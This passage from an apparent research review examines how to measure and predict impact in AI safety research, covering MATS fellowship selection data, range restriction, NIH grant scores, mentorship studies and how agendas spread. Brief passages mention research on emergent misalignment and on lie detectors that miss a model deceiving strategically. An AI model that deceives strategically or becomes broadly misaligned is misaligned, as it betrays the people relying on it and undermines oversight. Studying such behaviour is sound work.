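Citations tend to exaggerate the impact of work with an audience outside AI safety. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* warns that citations at best measure how much people discuss a paper. It reports that papers on the border of the field, such as those on self-driving cars, can dominate the counts because more people work on those subjects. Work that increases risk may also be highly cited. Training on human feedback made language models easier to control, but it also made them more useful as products. If this sped up the development of dangerous systems more than it helped control them, one of the most cited lines of safety research could have done more harm than good.

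Other valuable work gets few citations or none. By 2020 MIRI no longer published its research by default, and companies often keep private what they learn from training their own models. A forum post can change what several researchers work on, and a failed experiment can persuade a company to drop a bad safety method, without either being cited. Recent papers have also had little time to collect citations, so a ranking by total citations favours agendas that started early.

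Counting only citations from other safety papers would reduce some of the influence of readers outside the field. *Whose fairness?* did this for research on AI bias, and the ranking of topics by total citations hardly changed, except that language models overtook health. But researchers on an agenda mostly cite each other, so a large group could still rank highly without having made any AI system safer, and a small group might not appear at all even if a company has quietly adopted its method.

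## How well good researchers and good agendas can be recognised in advance

Even if impact is highly concentrated, funders and employers can use that fact only if they can predict where it will fall. In AI safety, the most detailed evidence on this comes from MATS, a research fellowship that places about 120 people per cohort with mentors. MATS (2026), an analysis generated on 10 May 2026, covers the roughly 2,200 applicants to the summer 2026 cohort and several earlier cohorts that mentors have since rated.

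The analysis is unsigned and is not on MATS's own website, and its text sometimes contradicts its tables, which are the better guide. For example, according to the text, the top tenth of applicants to the empirical track had a 60–70% chance of being picked by a mentor. But in the table, mentors picked 29% of the top fifth, so they picked at most 57% of the top tenth.

### How MATS scored its applicants

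A language model screened out applicants who clearly fell short and scored the rest against written criteria. The top 600 or so reached the last stage, where mentors ranked the people who had applied to work with them. About 120 received offers.

For people applying to do empirical research, MATS combined the marks into a composite score between 0 and 4:

composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

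Half of the technical mark came from machine-learning engineering, 30% from software engineering and 20% from mathematics. MATS also multiplied the research mark by 1 if an applicant's experience was directly relevant to her chosen mentors, by 0.85 if adjacent and by 0.6 if distant. An applicant with a research mark of 4 would lose 0.8 points for distant experience, so the composite includes a guess at the match effect.

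MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* measures success by the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen applicant whom mentors ranked has a higher score than a randomly chosen one whom they didn't. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The composite's AUC was 0.82 among all 1,683 applicants for empirical research (0.71 with the other tracks included). Among the 791 who reached the last stage, some of them by special routes, it was 0.68.

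The 0.82 overstates how well the composite predicts which applicants mentors will rank. Most applicants with low composites never reached a mentor, so the composite partly determined the result it was predicting. The 0.68 is a fairer figure. Two-thirds of the people mentors ranked had composites in the top fifth, but mentors did not rank 71% of the applicants in that fifth.

Some applicants reached the last stage despite composites that were too low to advance, and their results suggest what the composite misses. According to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, mentors ranked 11% of the 118 whom MATS added to fill out the pool, compared with 19% of everyone at that stage. Another 14 got through because of a coding test, and mentors ranked five of them. Mentors ranked none of the 14 people with the lowest composites among those who advanced normally. Neel Nanda, who runs his own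 selection process alongside MATS's, had 14 trainees whose composites were too low, and 57% of them were ranked, mostly by him. He may have seen abilities that an application doesn't show, or he may have favoured people he already knew.

Mentors also wanted different skills. Those working on interpretability emphasised mathematics and research skills, while those working on ways to supervise and control AI systems emphasised software engineering and soft skills. A single score for everyone is therefore a compromise between the needs of different agendas.

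A mentor's ranking of an applicant is also a forecast, so the AUC measures how well two forecasts agree. None of these figures measures whether the applicants went on to do good research.

### Tests of taste and of coding

About half of the empirical applicants at the last stage took a test of research taste, in which they evaluated a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* puts the test's AUC at 0.63, about the same as the composite's 0.62 for the same 393 people. Mentors ranked 47% of those who exceeded expectations on the test and 12% of those who fell below them. The test scores were almost unrelated to the composites, so the test seems to measure something other than the skills MATS had already marked. Combining the two raised the AUC to 0.67, though MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* could not rule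 out that the improvement was due to chance.

The test may have predicted the mentors' choices only because the mentors used it. MATS flagged 24 people for cheating with AI tools. Their average score was as high as that of the best honest group, but mentors ranked only three of them, so the mentors evidently knew something about the results. Nobody could yet say whether people with better taste did better research, because the cohort had just started.

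Three earlier cohorts took the same coding test, and MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* analyses their scores. The scores predicted who got in, with AUCs of 0.71, 0.70 and 0.78, but not how mentors later rated the fellows. The rank correlations between scores and ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02, where 1 would mean the two orders matched perfectly and 0 that they were unrelated. MATS calls this a paradox and recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it.

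### Why a good test can look useless

Mentors rated only the people who had been good enough to get in. Suppose ten people take a test, and we could see how well each of them would later perform:

| Test score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later performance | 3 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 8 |

Across all ten people, the correlation between test score and performance is 0.79. An employer who hires the four with the highest scores gets an average performance of 8.5, while the six she rejects would have averaged 3.5. But among the four she hired, the correlation is only 0.12, so if she looked only at them, she would conclude that the test barely predicts performance.

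This is called range restriction. The people who remain after selection have similar scores, so the differences between them are mostly due to other things.

Selecting on several qualities at once adds another distortion. *A 'compensatory selection' effect with standardized tests*, by Huber, Cohen and Staub, illustrates this with basketball. Among 540 players in the top American league in 2018, height did not predict success, even though they ranged from 5 feet 9 inches to 7 feet 3. Height helps, but a short player reaches that league only if he is exceptional in other ways. Similarly, a fellowship admits a weak programmer only if the rest of her application is strong. In the paper's simulations, a worthless test that selectors had relied on was negatively correlated with success among the people they admitted, so a correlation near zero can be a sign that the test works.

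Weighted by size, the three MATS cohorts average −0.09, with a margin of error from about −0.23 to 0.06. That would fit either a worthless test that MATS had relied on a little or a fairly useful one. Fellows with high coding scores got noticeably lower ratings for their commitment to MATS's mission (−0.29, −0.33 and −0.14), but not for research execution. We would expect this pattern if MATS had admitted some people for their programming despite weaker motivation. MATS may have other reasons to drop the test, but these data don't show that it fails to identify good researchers. To find out whether it does, MATS would have to admit some people with low scores at random.

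MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found a rank correlation of 0.05 between the composite and applicants' results on Anthropic and OpenAI's own five-hour engineering test. Only 87 people finished the test. All of them had already passed several rounds of selection, so range restriction weakens this evidence too.

The organisers of a student fellowship on effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, similarly noticed that some people they had barely admitted became very involved. They compared interview scores with later involvement in four cohorts and found rank correlations between −0.23 and 0.10, so they decided to admit everyone above a basic standard. Readers raised the basketball objection, and the organisers answered that in some cohorts they had rejected fewer than half of their interviewees. That is a reasonable reply,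 because range restriction is milder when few people are rejected. But the cohorts were so small that a correlation of 0.5 would have been within the margin of error in all four. The organisers were also predicting enthusiasm, which may be harder or easier to predict than research ability.

### Predicting ratings and publications

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines everything measured at application, including coding scores, education, experience and, in the two later cohorts, reviewers' marks. These explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variance in mentors' ratings in the three cohorts. The accompanying text gives the figure as "<25%", which is wrong for two of them.

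The true figures are probably lower than the table's, because MATS tested each model on the same people it was fitted to. The two later models used about seven to nine features on 67 and 55 people. With samples that small, features unrelated to the outcome would explain 11–17% of the variance by chance. After correcting for this, the models explain almost none of the variance in the earliest cohort, about a quarter in the next and about an eighth in the last. The sample sizes are also in doubt, since MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* gives 37 people for the earliest cohort instead of 57.

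Explaining a quarter or an eighth of the variance is still useful, since it corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 or 0.35. The correlation among all applicants could be higher because of range restriction. MATS is more pessimistic. It thinks applications can at best identify the people least likely to succeed, and that ranking people within the top fifth is largely guesswork.

Human judgement seems to have been the most informative part of the application. In MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, reviewers' marks for qualities such as independence and publication record explained 16–18% of the variance in ratings, while a language model's counts of each applicant's skills explained 5–6%. The comparison is slightly biased against the language model's marking, because MATS tested only a simplified version of it.

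References added less information. Fellows with a referee from an AI safety organisation had an average rating of 7.65, compared with 7.31 for the others, but MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that having such a referee did not help predict ratings once reviewers' marks were taken into account. Fellows with an academic referee in AI had lower ratings than those without one.

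The mentors' ratings are a rough measure. Mentors gave separate marks for domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single factor accounted for 60–69% of the variance in these marks. MATS interprets this as a halo effect, in which a mentor's general impression of a fellow influences every mark. Many mentors were also judging their own selection decisions, because they had chosen the fellows they rated.

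The average rating also stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 over four cohorts, even as MATS changed how it selected people. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* suggests that the quality of the applicants is the limiting factor. But mentors may judge each fellow against others they have supervised recently, in which case the average would hardly move even if the fellows got much better.

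A rating also depends on the project. A mentor will probably think better of a fellow who joins a promising agenda and gets good results. MATS attributes much of the unexplained variance to the project and to how well fellow and mentor suit each other. So ratings reflect the agenda and the match as well as the qualities of the researcher that an application might reveal.

Publications depend less on a mentor's opinion, but MATS has had even less success in predicting them. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78 in four cohorts of 21 to 87 people, but it again tests each model on the people it was fitted to. By a rough calculation, a model with that many random numbers as features would reach 0.65 to 0.8 on groups of that size, so these results are not evidence that MATS can tell who will publish.

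The publication rates are also hard to compare. They range from 94% in one cohort to 14% in the latest, which had had only about six months to publish. Alumni mostly credit the fellowship with connections and a stronger résumé, either of which might help someone publish regardless of ability.

Physicists' first twenty papers were a good guide to their later ones, but the first paper alone was not. Fellowship applicants usually have much closer to one paper than to twenty, so it isn't surprising that early forecasts of people are poor.

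### Judging proposals

MATS has less evidence about agendas. It judges them when it chooses mentors (87 applied for winter 2024–25, according to *mats mentor selection*), but its analysis covers only the fellows. Its closest evidence concerns the research plans that fellows write during the programme. In MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, reviewers' scores for these plans had rank correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 with mentors' ratings, and between −0.03 and 0.08 with whether the fellow went on to publish. Either the reviewers couldn't tell which plans were good, or a good plan has little to do with publishing soon afterwards.

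Medical research offers much larger samples. The NIH ranks grant proposals by percentile, and *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* summarises an analysis of more than 130,000 grants funded between 1980 and 2008. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer patents.

The 15% difference is between applicants with similar publications, past grants and institutions. Without adjusting for these, the difference was about 20%. The applicant's CV can therefore account for only about a quarter of the reviewers' success, and they seem to have learned the rest from the proposal. This is the best available evidence that experts can judge an idea's value separately from the proposer's reputation, though reviewers may also know things about applicants that aren't on their CVs.

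*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better, the range in which the NIH now has to choose. Among these grants, the scores explained only about 1% of the variance in results. The AUC for predicting which grants would get above-median citations was 0.54, barely better than chance. Of the grants with the best possible score, 17% produced nothing that anyone cited.

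The two analyses are compatible. Fang and colleagues found that each extra point on the scale went with 9.6 fewer citations. A score ten points worse would therefore mean about 96 fewer, which is a third of what the average grant in the full data collected (291). But individual grants vary so widely that the difference is hard to see between any two of them. An agency that funds thousands of grants would gain by following the scores, but they would be little help to a small funder deciding between two good proposals. Some of the difference may also be due to when the grants were awarded, because recent grants had to score better to win funding and recent papers get more citations.

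Range restriction affects these results as well. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, point out that the NIH funds few proposals with poor scores and doesn't choose those few at random. It also asks applicants to fix problems the reviewers found, so the funded research may be better than the proposal they scored. Reviewers are probably better at separating good proposals from bad ones than the funded grants suggest. *Alternative models* concludes that they rank proposals fairly well at the extremes and poorly near the cutoff for acceptance.

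Experts also disagree about finished work. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes a 2014 experiment in which the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, assigned 170 of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the committees reached different decisions on 43 of the 166 papers that both reviewed, or 26%.

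If each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would have disagreed on 37.5% of them, so a disagreement rate of 26% is better than chance. But at that acceptance rate, each committee would still have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. These reviewers could read the papers' results, whereas a proposal for a new agenda has no results to read.

Few studies have directly tested whether anyone can predict which research ideas will work. In the experiment that randomly assigned ideas to researchers, reviewers had overrated the effectiveness of the language model's ideas but rated the human experts' ideas about right on average. They may still have been unable to tell the best of the experts' ideas from the worst. Language models might be better judges, but the *IdeaTaste* benchmark doesn't show whether they are, because it doesn't test whether ideas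 succeed.

### Which is harder to foresee

Good agendas are probably harder to recognise in advance than good researchers. A researcher produces one result after another, so an employer can improve a forecast by waiting for a few more papers. An agenda may take a decade to succeed or fail, and it does so only once. Its early papers also share assumptions, so ten promising results may all turn out to be worthless if one of those assumptions is wrong.

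The figures also suggest that good agendas are harder to recognise in advance than good researchers, but they are not really comparable. What MATS knew about its applicants correlated at roughly 0.35 to 0.5 with mentors' ratings in the two later cohorts, while grant scores among the better proposals correlated at about 0.1 with citations. A supervisor's opinion a few months later is much easier to predict than citations over many years, and MATS could not show that it had predicted publications. A grant score also judges the applicant together with the idea. The conclusion that agendas are harder to judge therefore depends mostly on the argument about repetition, and better data could overturn it.

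If it is right, a funder might do better to select people even in a field where agendas matter more. World B is such a field, with multipliers of 3.4 for agenda quality and 1.6 for talent. Suppose a funder's judgement of people has a correlation of 0.4 with their true talent, and her judgement of agendas has a correlation of 0.1 with their true quality. A person she rates one standard deviation above average will have about 22% more impact than average, while an agenda she rates equally highly will have only about 13% more. Selecting agendas would become the better choice if her judgement of them reached a correlation of about 0.16. Nobody has measured judgements of safety agendas well enough to say whether they reach that level.

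## Whether mentorship develops research ability

A funder who struggles to pick out good researchers in advance might still be able to produce them. Fellowships such as MATS try to do this, and many of their alumni now have research jobs. But those alumni may have succeeded because of what the programme taught them (a training effect) or because it admitted people who would have succeeded anyway (a selection effect).

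Suppose a fellowship admits 100 people, and 80 of them are doing safety research two years later. The fellowship added ten researchers if 70 would have been doing it anyway, but 60 if only 20 would have. The alumni record is the same in both cases, so to estimate how many researchers it added, the fellowship has to find out what happened to similar people who did not attend.

The cleanest comparison is a lottery, in which a programme randomly admits half of the applicants it finds hardest to choose between and later compares them with the other half. Even this would measure the effect of everything that comes with admission, including contacts and a better résumé, so it would overstate the effect of teaching alone. The best studies of scientists don't use lotteries, but two of them use historical events that came fairly close to one.

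### Doctors who trained during the Vietnam War

During the Vietnam War, young American doctors could meet their military obligation by doing research at the NIH for two or three years. This drew many applicants who would otherwise have had little interest in a research career. *Long-Term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2019) followed 3,075 men who reached the interview stage between 1965 and 1975, of whom 1,929 attended the programme and 1,146 did not.

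The attendees did much better than the non-attendees, but interviewers had favoured applicants who already had publications, doctorates or academic honours. Suppose a programme admits 80 of 100 applicants who have published before and 20 of 100 who haven't. The published applicants go on to write 60 papers each if admitted and 40 if rejected, while the unpublished ones write 30 if admitted and 20 if rejected. Attending raises everyone's output by half, but it seems to more than double output, because the average attendee writes 54 papers and the average non-attendee 24. The team corrected for this selection effect by weighting.

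Weighting counts applicants more heavily when their admission result was unlikely. Only one in five unpublished applicants got in, so each of them counts five times, while each published applicant who got in counts 1.25 times. After weighting, the admitted and rejected groups each contain equal numbers of published and unpublished applicants. Their averages become 45 and 30 papers, which matches the true increase of 50%.

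Azoulay and colleagues calculated such weights from each applicant's medical school, planned hospital, earlier papers and other details. They also adjusted for people leaving research, so the figure for papers estimates what would have happened if everyone had stayed.

| Outcome | Attended | Did not attend | Estimated effect after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers over a career | 77.8 | 37.3 | 64% more |
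| First job in research | 69% | 46% | 17 percentage points more |
| Joined the scientific elite, for example by winning a Nobel Prize | 7.7% | 2.2% | 1.8 times the odds |

More than half of the gap in papers remained after weighting. Before weighting, attendees' odds of joining the elite were about 3.7 times those of non-attendees, and weighting shrank this advantage more than it did the gap in papers.

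The programme seems to have increased attendees' research output more than the quality of each paper. Before weighting, attendees' papers averaged about 66 citations and non-attendees' about 53, a difference of 24%. By comparison, one standard deviation of Q, the constant that describes how well a scientist's papers consistently do, corresponds to a difference of at least 60%. After weighting, Azoulay and colleagues found large increases in both ordinary and highly cited papers, with only a slightly larger increase for the highly cited ones.

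Attendees also did different research. Basic science made up 20% of their papers, compared with 11% for non-attendees who published. They also wrote more translational papers, which connect laboratory findings to the treatment of patients. The NIH encouraged its trainees to do this kind of work, and the team doubts that interviewers could have detected a gift for it in advance. If the team is right, the training influenced people's choice of agenda for the rest of their careers.

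Weighting can correct only for recorded differences, and interviewers may have noticed enthusiasm that did not appear on an application. Attendees had applied to an average of 3.9 NIH institutes and non-attendees to 2.9, which may mean that attendees were keener on research from the start. But the interviewers seem to have been guessing much of the time. Harold Varmus, who later won a Nobel Prize, thought he got in because he had studied literature. His interviewer was married to a poet who had complained that her husband's colleagues seldom talked about books.

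The effect was at least as large among applicants with no publications, whose promise was hardest to judge. The team calculated that unrecorded differences could explain the whole effect only if they were more closely tied to admission than all the recorded ones. The 64% may well be too high, but selection is unlikely to explain all of it.

People who stayed for three years published 106% more than non-attendees, and those who stayed for two published 49% more. The extra year of training may not explain the difference, because after two years the mentors knew who was good and could encourage those people to stay.

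Most non-attendees received research training elsewhere, and attendees spent only about six months longer in training overall. The study therefore compares the NIH with ordinary training, and it suggests that the content of the training mattered. The NIH trainees worked among unusually many accomplished scientists, could take evening courses in basic science, and had more freedom than most trainees to choose their own problems. They also stayed for at least two years, whereas the summer 2022 MATS programme lasted three months.

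### Doctoral students who lost their professors

The Nazi government's dismissals of 1933 and 1934 separated students from their teachers. In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) studied 690 people who received doctorates in mathematics from German universities between 1923 and 1938. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 mathematicians, while 15 of the 33 departments lost none. Waldinger compared how students' results changed in departments that lost professors with how they changed elsewhere.

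Strong students sought out Göttingen and Berlin, so their success doesn't show that the teaching there was better. The dismissals remove much of this selection effect because they changed the departments for reasons unrelated to the students. Even students who finished in 1938 had typically entered university around 1930, before the dismissals.

Waldinger measured a department's quality by how often other researchers cited its professors' earlier papers. Overall, 19% of students became full professors, and the average student received 11 lifetime citations. Raising department quality by one standard deviation increased a student's chance of becoming a full professor by 10 percentage points and her lifetime citations by 6.3. These effects are large. Established scientists, by contrast, were no less productive after losing their department colleagues, so the quality of the people around a researcher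 seems to matter most at the beginning of her career.

Some of the harm might have come from the disruption of losing a supervisor halfway through a dissertation. But some departments lost their less productive members, which raised their average quality, so Waldinger could compare these losses with losses that lowered it.

The study is less clear about what the students got from good professors. It measures the quality of whole departments, so it doesn't show how much any one mentor contributed. A leading mathematician can teach a student to think, but can also give her a good problem or write a recommendation letter that gets her a job. If students did better because they were given good problems, part of this training effect is due to the choice of research agenda.

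### Students of future prizewinners

Yifang Ma, Satyam Mukherjee and Brian Uzzi used data on 37,157 scientists to compare mentors with similar fields, universities, publications, citations and numbers of students. In each group of similar mentors, one later won a major prize. The team looked only at students from before the award, when the prize could not yet have attracted better applicants (Kellogg Insight, *What's the Secret Ingredient to Great Mentorship?*, 2020).

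According to Kellogg Insight, students of future prizewinners were almost six times as likely to become superstars, meaning scientists who had won major prizes, belonged to the National Academy of Sciences and were among the most cited quarter of their field. In their own summary, the researchers report only a two- to fourfold increase in the chance of such successes.

Students of future prizewinners published less and received fewer citations than students of the other mentors for the first ten years, and overtook them only in the second decade. Uzzi suggests that they had learned to pursue more controversial ideas, which take longer to win acceptance. If good mentoring works this way, counting a fellow's papers a year or two after a programme could make the better mentors look worse.

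Either better training or better connections could explain why the advantage appears late. By the second decade some of the mentors would have won their prizes, and a famous mentor can nominate former students for honours and recommend them for jobs.

Students may also have recognised the better mentors before those mentors won prizes. *Identification of successful mentoring communities using network-based analysis* cites interviews by the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman, who found that most American Nobel laureates had chosen their mentors selectively. Many had worked under another laureate, generally before either of them had won. A student who can spot an exceptional scientist among several with the same publication record probably has good judgement already. This makes the study weaker evidence of a training effect than the other two, where the outcome depended less on students' choices.

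The most successful students of future prizewinners worked on topics different from their mentors'. The team infers that mentors pass on ways of finding and approaching problems, since subject knowledge would help most on the mentor's own topics. But students who can find a good topic of their own may have been more talented to begin with. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) similarly found that, among 18,856 biomedical researchers, those who combined the ideas of their graduate and postdoctoral mentors were more likely to succeed, and that postdoctoral mentors mattered more. These researchers also chose their mentors, so differences in talent could explain this result too.

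### What safety programmes know about their alumni

Safety programmes mostly evaluate themselves by surveying participants, and the surveys can be very small. The *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, for example, draws on 16 replies at the end of the programme and 18 about five months later.

In 2025 MATS surveyed alumni of all its cohorts and received 123 replies. The survey asked how the fellowship had helped them:

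| What alumni credited | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Greater research or technical skill | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from a mentor | 21 |
| Individual support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Something else | 6 |

MATS concludes that connections and credentials dominate and that alumni named skill less often, but skill comes first in the table. The conclusion makes more sense if résumés, connections and references count as one category, with 75 mentions against 32 for skill. But one person could have named all three, so those 75 mentions may come from far fewer people.

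People also find it hard to judge their own skill. An alumna knows that her mentor wrote her a reference, but she can't know how good a researcher she would have become without the fellowship. People who have done well were probably more likely to respond. The career data also look unreliable, because all 18 respondents from the latest cohort are listed as working at a leading AI company and 94% of them are listed as working at a safety organisation.

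The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that over 60% of participants still saw their publication record as an obstacle at the end of the programme. This suggests that a fellowship does not remove the need for credentials.

*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers more than 600 alumni of various safety fellowships and reports that 80% now work in AI safety. The compiler judged this by eye, without a formal definition. The figure is also weak evidence about any single programme, because people often attend several. MATS shares 13 alumni with the mentoring programme SPAR and nine with AI Safety Camp, where beginners work on projects in teams. Adding up each programme's successful alumni would count some people two or three times.

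No safety programme appears to have published a comparison of its participants with similar applicants it rejected, or to have tested participants' research skills before and after the programme. MATS tracks its fellows' papers and citations, with 584 entries for five generations of cohorts, and it could collect the same information about applicants it narrowly rejected. In the summer 2026 round, about 480 applicants reached the last stage but received no offer. MATS already has their scores, so it could weight these applicants as Azoulay and colleagues did.

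A lottery would give a clearer answer but take several years. Suppose MATS chose 100 borderline applicants and admitted half of them at random. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 20 percentage points between the two groups in the share who later worked in research. Over four cohorts, that gap would fall to about 10 points, enough to detect an effect as large as the 17-point effect at the NIH.

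### What mentors try to teach

John Wentworth, whose natural abstractions agenda Soares reviewed favourably, trained about a dozen people through MATS in the summer of 2022. In *MATS Models*, he describes dividing them into teams of three, each with a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator", who asks questions to draw out the others' ideas and writes them up clearly. Few people are good at all three of theory, experiments and writing, so he looked for one person with each skill.

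The roles are meant to support each other. There are far too many possible theories to test one by one, so participants use theory to decide where to look and experiments to rule out most of the possibilities. Wentworth wanted experiments that could reveal several things at once, including things nobody had thought to ask about. But he found that participants relied heavily on his feedback to design them, so this exercise may be hard to run without him.

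In many of the exercises, participants practise making vague ideas precise. In one, a participant reads the summary of a technical paper from an unfamiliar field and stops after each sentence to invent a concrete example. A partner is supposed to complain whenever the example is too abstract, but Wentworth found that nearly everyone was too polite about this.

In another exercise, participants turn an intuition into a mathematical claim. A participant might start by noticing that getting ten guests to the same party requires all ten invitations to give the same time and place. She then generalizes this to the claim that steering the world towards one narrow outcome requires many actions to point in the same direction, and tries to define each part of that claim mathematically. Her partner asks for examples and repeats the idea back, but must not suggest ideas of his own, because somebody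 else's idea can easily replace a half-formed intuition.

These skills would help on many agendas, so teaching them would increase a researcher's talent. Participants told Wentworth that the exercises were valuable, but he does not know whether the skills last. The training took only three weeks, and he thinks he would need about a year to produce researchers with skills like his own. Trainees would spend much of that year on technical study and on trying to solve famously hard problems outright. Wentworth has spent at least a month on each of several such problems, including the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved question about whole numbers.

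### Whether people can learn to choose an agenda

Wentworth also tries to teach people what to work on. He believes most newcomers to alignment start with the same few bad ideas. By his estimate, about three-quarters of those from machine learning first propose some version of training an AI to help align AI, for instance by having it explain another system's internals or find flaws in that system's plans. He thinks it usually takes about five years to get from there to something plausibly useful.

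His main remedy is an exercise called the game tree of alignment. Participants list a strategy, ways it could fail, ways to repair it and ways the repairs could fail, and then look for obstacles that keep coming up. About 15 people did this in one enormous document, and many complained that it was unmanageable.

Wentworth points out that he, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant, another alignment theorist, all arrived by different routes at roughly the same problem, which is how an AI's internal concepts correspond to human ones. He says Christiano reached it within months of adopting a similar method, after years on approaches that Wentworth considers dead ends. Their agreement is some evidence that the problem is important, but people in a small field read each other's work, so they may have shared mistaken assumptions.

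He estimated, very tentatively, that the summer programme had saved the typical participant about three years. If people can learn to choose agendas this quickly, mentoring could be extremely valuable. In World B, learning to choose better agendas would raise a researcher's impact more than a comparable improvement in her talent.

But the estimate depends on Wentworth's own opinion of which ideas are good. One alignment researcher replied that the supposedly bad ideas are reasonable directions, though each is an entire research topic and far from a finished solution. By 2025 several of the field's agendas used AI to supervise or explain AI. Wentworth could answer that popular agendas may still be bad. So nobody can yet say whether a programme that moved people off these agendas would have saved them years or sent them away from useful work.

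Other readers worried that newcomers would learn to dismiss ideas because their mentors did, and would inherit any mistakes in the mentors' reasoning. Wentworth responded that he normally gives very little feedback on participants' ideas for this reason. In one exercise he did teach them to predict his objections, but he told them to keep this model of his views separate from their own. Participants later told him they had predicted his objection and still disagreed with it. This is a good sign, and it fits the finding that students of future prizewinners do best on topics of their own.

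A programme can also spread mistakes that no mentor intended to teach. One alumnus of MATS's second cohort finished it believing that language models were unlikely to become dangerous as long as developers added only a little reinforcement learning, and told newcomers so in a public talk. The alumnus later rejected this view and blamed ideas fashionable at the time. Some readers agreed, but one thought the new view was probably further from the truth. When experts disagree like this, a programme's staff cannot tell from participants' changed views whether their judgement has improved.

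### Whether mentors find ability or create it

Ngo wants to aim outreach only at the very best people, which assumes that exceptional ability already exists and that the field mainly needs to find it. Q stays stable over most careers, which seems to support him. But Q is based on published papers, and scientists have usually completed much of their training by the time they publish, so a stable Q could reflect either innate ability or ability acquired as students.

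The link between Mathematical Olympiad scores and later citations is better evidence for his view, because contestants compete before they have any research training. The NIH study also partly supports it, since more than half of the attendees' advantage in joining the scientific elite disappeared after weighting. All of the study's applicants were medical graduates who had passed a first screening, so it doesn't show that the same training would have worked on less able people.

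However, some able people do not become researchers without help. Anthony Fauci, who attended the NIH programme and later directed the government's institute for infectious diseases, said that without it he would probably have been practising medicine in New York. If he was right, the programme brought an able researcher into science, whether or not it also improved his ability.

MATS may have a similar effect. When it asked its summer 2023 participants what they might otherwise have done, allowing more than one answer, 50% mentioned independent research over the summer, 46% studying on their own and 41% a job at a technology company. Participants who would have done safety research anyway gain from the fellowship only if it improves their work or gets them a better position. If someone would otherwise have stayed at a technology company, the fellowship could add a whole career to the field,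 even if it taught them nothing they couldn't have learned elsewhere.

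## Whether an agenda stays productive beyond its originators

Most newcomers to AI safety join an agenda that somebody else started. If agenda quality drives impact, competent newcomers should get good results from a good agenda, even if they never meet its originators. If talent drives impact, an agenda should become less productive when its originators leave, unless equally able people take over.

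We can test whether an agenda stays productive beyond its originators by asking whether people outside the originating group produced findings that changed later work, and whether they kept to the agenda's original aim.

Outsiders are people who neither started the agenda nor work with those who did, so a former colleague of an originator is a weaker example of one than a stranger. A finding changes later work when other researchers adopt a method, abandon one or ask a different question because of it. Replicating a result isn't enough, although it makes the result more trustworthy.

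The aim matters because people can continue an agenda under the same name without pursuing its original purpose. Suppose some researchers set out to find hidden plans inside AI systems, and ten years later a thousand engineers use their tools to make chatbots cheaper to run. The agenda would look like a great success, but it would no longer serve the purpose for which it was funded. Researchers are sometimes right to drop an aim, though, because they have learned that it is out of reach.

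### What helps and hinders diffusion

Newcomers can start sooner if others have described the problem and published the tools. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) investigated why training a model on one kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general. Nadaf, an independent researcher, used a model, three misaligned versions of it and training data that other people had already released.

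Cheap experiments help too, because a newcomer without a large budget can afford some failures. Quick feedback also helps. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind tries to find out within two weeks whether a new direction is working, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team's account of its research strategy. At that pace, a researcher can test about 25 directions a year.

Unwritten judgement is harder to pass on. Wentworth's trainees needed his feedback to design good experiments, and Nanda's team describes a similar difficulty. It advises most researchers to put strict time limits on curiosity-driven research, partly because it requires more research taste. The team makes an exception for Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which it considers unusually successful at exploring freely, but doubts that the same reasons apply to many readers.

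An agenda's easy results also run out. Nanda's team thinks it is now much easier to have a large impact by interpreting models that reason step by step than by improving older interpretability methods, because fewer people have explored the newer subject. Researchers who join an agenda late may therefore achieve less than equally able researchers who joined early, making the originators look more talented than they were.

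A clear measure of success makes an agenda easier to join, but it can also lead people away from the original aim. Nanda's team gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it openly writes that it should lie. The detector would do very well on a benchmark made of such cases but fail to catch a model that deceives strategically.

### Mechanistic interpretability

Olah pursued mechanistic interpretability at three companies. The agenda's most ambitious aim is to describe everything a neural network computes the way one might describe an ordinary program. According to 80,000 Hours, the field grew from a handful of people to potentially hundreds in about five years, and the newcomers included groups at DeepMind, several non-profits and universities such as MIT and Harvard.

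Many of them worked on sparse autoencoders, which Olah's group at Anthropic popularized with *Towards Monosemanticity* in 2023. A neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so its activity is hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the model's activity as a combination of a few "features" from a very long list. Researchers hoped that each feature would stand for one concept, such as a particular city or an intention to deceive.

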